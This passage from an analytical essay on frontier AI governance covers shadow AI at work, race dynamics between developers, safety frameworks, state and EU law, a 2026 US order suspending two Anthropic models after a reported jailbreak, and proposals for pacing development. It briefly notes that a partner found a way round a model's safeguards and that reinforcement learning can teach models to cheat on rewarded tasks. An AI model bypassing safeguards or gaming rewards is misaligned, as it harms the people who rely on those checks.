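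*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) collects more survey evidence that people use AI without permission, a practice called "shadow AI". In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people worldwide, 58% of employees regularly used AI at work. More of them used free public tools (70%) than tools from their employer (42%). The survey also found that 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. A 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn found that 78% of people who used AI at work brought their own tools, though Microsoft has an interest in that finding because it sells workplace AI.

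Much of this use is for tasks such as summarising documents, checking code and preparing reports, according to *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026). Some of it happens through AI features built into software the employer already uses, so a list of approved products won't catch all of it.

The surveys don't show that slow review caused the rule-breaking. People may use a personal chatbot because it is better or more familiar, or because they don't know the policy. Still, unapproved use weakens the case for a long review. Suppose half the nurses have switched to personal chatbots by the time the reply tool arrives. Testing the official tool now protects only the other nurses' patients, so its value falls from $3 million to $1.5 million, less than the month's delay costs. The personal chatbots also do harm, and the hospital has no logs that would reveal it.

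Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after staff uploaded confidential source code to a public chatbot. Such a ban can protect secrets if people obey it, but the 61% who hide their AI use would be hard to catch. For low-risk work, the hospital would do better to approve a decent meeting summariser quickly and tell staff to use it. For dosing, it should make staff wait for a properly tested tool and block unofficial ones, because a poorly tested tool would be worse than the delay.

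### Does good governance speed up adoption?

BCG recommends a short online form that sorts each proposal into one of four categories. "Self-service" projects, at least 75% of the total, would clear in hours. Up to 20% would reuse protections from similar projects and clear in days. Another 5% to 15% would get a full expert review, and a few uses would be forbidden. These figures are the consultancy's estimates, with no measurements from companies that tried the scheme and no comparison group.

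Spending less time on low-risk proposals could make review much faster overall. Suppose a hospital gets 100 proposals a year and spends 40 hours reviewing each, or 4,000 hours. If it instead spent one hour on each of 75 low-risk proposals, eight on each of 20 others and 40 on each of the remaining five, the total would fall to 435. The hospital could double the time it spends on the five hardest cases and still save more than 3,300 hours. But about four fifths of the saving comes from assuming that three quarters of the proposals are low-risk. Liu and colleagues tried their risk framework on seven example agents and rated none of them low-risk. A hospital whose proposals mostly involve patients might save much less.

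This supports the claim that sorted review is faster than giving everything a full review, which is narrower than BCG's claim. Even a good process delays the first release compared with no review. It might still save time over several years by preventing a failure that would shut the programme down, or by letting later projects reuse earlier work. BCG offers no evidence of how often either happens.

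Even if companies with better governance do adopt AI faster, the governance might not be the reason. A well-run company probably has clearer responsibilities, better data and more skilled engineers, which help with both governance and adoption. Adoption could also lead to better governance, since a company with hundreds of AI projects needs a review process more than a company with three. The same doubt applies to IBM's finding, cited in *Detecting Shadow AI*, that data breaches cost $670,000 more on average at organisations with a lot of shadow AI. Those organisations may have had worse security in general, and IBM has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells security products.

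A hospital group could test the claim fairly cheaply by introducing the new form at a few randomly chosen hospitals first and comparing them with the rest on days to a decision, projects abandoned, unapproved use and harmful errors. If decisions got faster only because the form sent risky tools to the self-service lane, harmful errors should eventually rise at those hospitals. For rare harms, the group might have to wait years or audit a sample of the quick approvals.

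## Keeping to the rules when rivals may not

A frontier developer that delays a release for another month of tests may lose customers to a rival that didn't wait, while a hospital that delays its reply tool for the same reason loses only the month.

Suppose companies A and B have equally good models, and each model needs three more months of safety work. The table ranks the outcomes for each company from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's score first:

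| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A releases now | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by releasing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B waits, and 2 instead of 1 if B releases. B faces the same choice, so both release and get 2, although both would rather have waited and got 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to America's AI companies. By then more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international way to slow development. The Decoder reports that the signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone.

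A penalty of more than 1 point for releasing early solves the problem, since waiting is then better for a company whatever its rival does. If the company has only a 50% chance of being penalized, the penalty must be more than 2 points.

Repetition can also help. Suppose each company waits as long as the other does, but once either breaks the truce, both release early ever after. A company that keeps the truce gets 3 in every round, while one that breaks it gets 4 once and then 2 in each later round. If a company values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, keeping the truce is at least as good when

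3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*)

which simplifies to *d* ≥ ½. So a truce can hold between companies that care enough about later releases, provided each can see whether the other is waiting. It is likely to fail if a company believes the next model will decide the whole race, because later rounds then count for little.

The table may also exaggerate the reward for going first. OpenAI held back its largest training run in the summer of 2026 without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that caution attracts staff and, to some extent, customers. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and finds that those companies then take more interest in those practices. If the benefits of caution are large enough to bring the 4 below 3, a company will wait as long as it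 trusts its rival to wait too. But this is the account of Anthropic's own chief executive. One of the company's researchers, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September over the race between Anthropic and OpenAI, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

### OpenAI's competitor clause

Under its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company could even consider releasing a model with Critical abilities if a rival had already released a similar one. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, took this to mean that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone". Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute,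 a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, said that the race to the bottom was speeding up.

The clause is narrower than this criticism suggests. Before weakening its safeguards, OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must then announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

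Even so, the least careful company sets the minimum for everyone. Suppose three companies' safeguards rate 9, 8 and 3 out of 10. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the first two could drop to 4 and still truthfully say they were more careful than the third. Each could also argue that it was adding little to an existing danger, although the two changes together might add a lot. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, even though it wants to release its model.

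### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's early policies had a similar clause. According to GovAI, Anthropic said in 2023 that it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The public promise to pause was therefore always conditional, though many readers took it as binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

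In February 2026, Anthropic removed the promise and separated what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this has not yet happened but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

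Its policy has an appendix on competitors. "Highly capable" here means that a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can strongly argue that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
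| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or beat their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these promises requires a delay when two companies are level and one is careless, which is the situation that matters most. The first applies only when a company has a clear lead, and the second no longer applies if even one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases too, but this leaves the decision to its own judgement when commercial pressure is likely to be strongest.

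The second promise could still be useful. If several companies made it and could check each other's safety work, each would have a reason to wait for the others.

GovAI's researchers disliked the new policy at first but came to prefer it, on balance, to a promise they had never expected Anthropic to keep. They accept Anthropic's argument that the old version gave the company an incentive not to notice danger, since declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive protections or a pause. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added transparency, and they think Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if it believes no company can solve the problem alone.

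That last criticism was fair in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic had given up a promise and put little in its place. A company that says it can't be careful alone should at least ask for rules that bind its rivals. By the end of the year, Amodei was asking for such rules.

### What the law adds

Three sets of rules now turn some of these promises into duties:

| | Must the developer publish a framework? | Must it follow the framework? | Does it need approval to release a model? | Maximum penalty |
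|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027 | Yes | Yes | No | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU Code of Practice | It gives the framework to the EU's AI Office and publishes a summary where necessary | Yes, if it has signed | No | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

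SB 53's framework requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and send it regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban and brought the law close to California's.

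The Code of Practice is voluntary. Companies that sign it use it to show they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and companies that refuse, as Meta did in 2025, must show this another way. The European Commission doesn't approve models before release, but it can order a company to restrict or withdraw one, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers.

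The American fines are too small to change the payoffs much. Suppose releasing a month early would earn a company $100 million but carry a 50% chance of the maximum fine. In California, that maximum is $1 million per violation, so the expected cost of one violation would be $500,000. In the EU, the maximum for a company with $50 billion in annual turnover is $1.5 billion, so the expected cost would be $750 million. The Commission may never impose a fine that large, but the possibility gives a company's lawyers a much stronger reason to object to an early release. For a company that violates California's law, the damage to its reputation, and perhaps its share price, could also be worse than the fine.

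Under SB 53, a developer can also weaken an inconvenient promise in its framework without breaking the law, as long as it publishes any significant change and its reasons within 30 days. Because the law requires developers to keep their promises, it gives them a reason to promise less.

OpenAI and Anthropic have written separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI says its *Preparedness Framework* includes internal practices that go further than the law requires. If a regulator can enforce only the *Frontier Governance Framework*, some of OpenAI's strictest promises may remain voluntary.

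### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

None of these rules gives a government the power to approve each model before release, but for 18 days in June 2026, the US government used export law to much the same effect.

On 12 June, three days after the public launch of Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

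*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' reasons. According to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic. Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models shared.

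The order's legal basis was weak. The Commerce Department can tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department had often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but had never issued one this broad.

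Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. It cited a regulation on military intelligence uses in a short list of countries, including China and Russia, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. But the order covered people from every foreign country, and the letter didn't identify any military use.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether export rules cover use of the model. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable's users see its answers, not its weights or code. Commerce could argue that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on enough of its answers. But its rules exempt the finished form of a program from this kind of control, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct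 the original code from it.

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. In late June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. GovConWire's *Anthropic Restores Mythos 5 Access for Select US Organizations After Government Approval* describes the recipients as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day.

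In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) reports that Anthropic made several promises when the order ended, including to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Such a scale would have been useful on 12 June, when the two sides disagreed about the seriousness of a jailbreak.

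The order lacked a published standard and applied to only one company. The German broadcaster DW reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, but OpenAI could refuse a request more easily than an order. In the payoff table, a penalty on A alone may stop A from releasing, but B can still release and get the payoff of 4.

According to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said in its reply that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law.

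### Amodei's proposal

Amodei outlined such a law in November. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and let independent evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block training it considered too risky. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

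Under this plan the government makes the final decision, based partly on evidence from people who don't work for the developer. That is a large improvement on both a company judging itself and the June order. In an earlier essay that Rozenshtein quotes, Amodei also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Allowing appeals to a court or an independent panel would be one way to provide it.

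The wait is meant to slow a loop in which each model helps to build a better one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, and found that a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, while the 14-day wait that Anthropic has already adopted delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and 126 days is about a third of a year.

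These figures come from one model of a process that nobody has yet observed, so the exact numbers deserve little trust, but the reason for the small effect is more convincing. A wait can also give outsiders time to test an AI model before it starts changing its successors. This is only useful if someone can extend the wait when the tests go badly, because otherwise the company can let the 60 days run out.

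Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, objects that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China. Lifland therefore wants an immediate pause in AI research and development while the United States tries to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei opposes a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because it would delay AI's benefits.

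They disagree mostly about how long safety research needs. If a year or two is enough, American companies might be able to follow rules without the country losing its lead over China. If it needs ten years, American rules alone would eventually leave the careful companies behind, and China would take the place of company B in the payoff table. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China, but while keeping controls on exports to it. Nobody has good evidence for either timescale, which is a reason to begin negotiating before knowing whether an agreement will be necessary.

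### OpenAI's successive limits

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, with adequate safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Pachocki had already suggested perplexity as a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

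Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gave every correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity instead, called the loss, which here would be about 2.08.

A company could promise not to train a model to a loss below, say, 1.9 until it had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. A loss limit has a practical advantage over many capability thresholds because loss is a single number that changes fairly smoothly as models improve, and a company can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training.

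In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company by publishing its loss figures and offering to collaborate. But Kaplan argues that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

The first and third objections are connected. Loss describes a model after the first stage of training, when it has learned to predict text, but before reinforcement learning has taught it to write programs or solve scientific problems. Suppose two models have the same loss and one is then trained for months to attack computer systems. That model may become far more dangerous without coming any closer to the limit. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its model with more reinforcement learning. This training can also teach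 a model to cheat if the tasks reward cheating.

A company might be able to game a loss-based rule simply by making its model worse at predicting some irrelevant kind of text. This would raise the loss it reports without making the model safer.

Pachocki's version allows other measurements alongside loss, and Kaplan wants any complete scheme to deal with the drawbacks. Tests of finished models would help with the first drawback, and loss could then serve as an early warning rather than the limit itself.

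The proposal is weaker on who decides. As Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt the limits individually, report its own loss and presumably judge for itself whether it had reached the milestone. Nothing would stop a rival from refusing to join. To keep a truce, companies would need to know roughly how fast the others were moving. Published figures would at least show them that, and independent evaluators inside each company could check the figures. Companies that agree among themselves to hold back products may also face problems under competition law, which is another reason to involve a government.

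OpenAI also wants legislation. In September, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), called in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* for compulsory national rules based on models' capabilities, with independent assessment, incident reporting and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. OpenAI supports SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and Lehane acknowledged it was now backing some California bills it had not endorsed before.

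### Regulatory capture

In December, Axios reported that Sacks had described Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture, which happens when an industry shapes rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company with thousands of employees can pay for auditors and evaluators and withstand a 60-day wait much more easily than a new competitor can. A limit on how fast anyone may advance also protects whoever is ahead.

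Amodei had already acknowledged the accusation in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that Anthropic had supported regulation even when this brought charges of hype and regulatory capture. But a company pursuing its own interests might also persist despite such charges. Lehane's better reply is that frontier companies already set most of their own rules, so independent checks would take power away from them. The requirements would also apply to a handful of well-resourced laboratories rather than start-ups or researchers far from the frontier. Anthropic likewise asks governments, in its policy, to spare smaller developers unnecessary work.

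A bill's details would show who is right. Letting today's leading companies choose the auditors, or making every new company wait for permission regardless of what its model could do, would suggest regulatory capture. The bill would look much less like capture if it applied only above a stated level of danger, cost the largest companies the most and gave rejected developers a quick appeal.

| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | Smaller developers |
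|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's law | Government | Risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators inside the company | Depends on the level at which the law applies |
| OpenAI's successive limits | Each company that joins | Loss, other measurements, progress in monitoring | Unaffected until they approach a limit |
| OpenAI's national rules | Congress, with independent assessors | Tests of capability | Exempt if far from the frontier |

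Open-weight developers are harder to fit into these frameworks. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes the underlying dispute as one over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. Lehane favours both open and closed models and argues that most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier, so rules for frontier models need not restrict them.

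But Lehane also expects open models to come steadily closer to today's frontier. A law that covers only the few leading companies could one day exempt an open model with GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, because better models would exist by then. If the law instead applies at a fixed level of danger, the open model will eventually reach it. Its developer can't monitor or recall the copies, so it won't be able to offer the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic rely on.

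A fixed level is the better choice, because an attacker doesn't care whether a model is still the best available. It would not restrict most open models for now. Once a model reached that level, though, its developer would have to keep the weights private unless defenders had already repaired enough software to make the same abilities much less dangerous.
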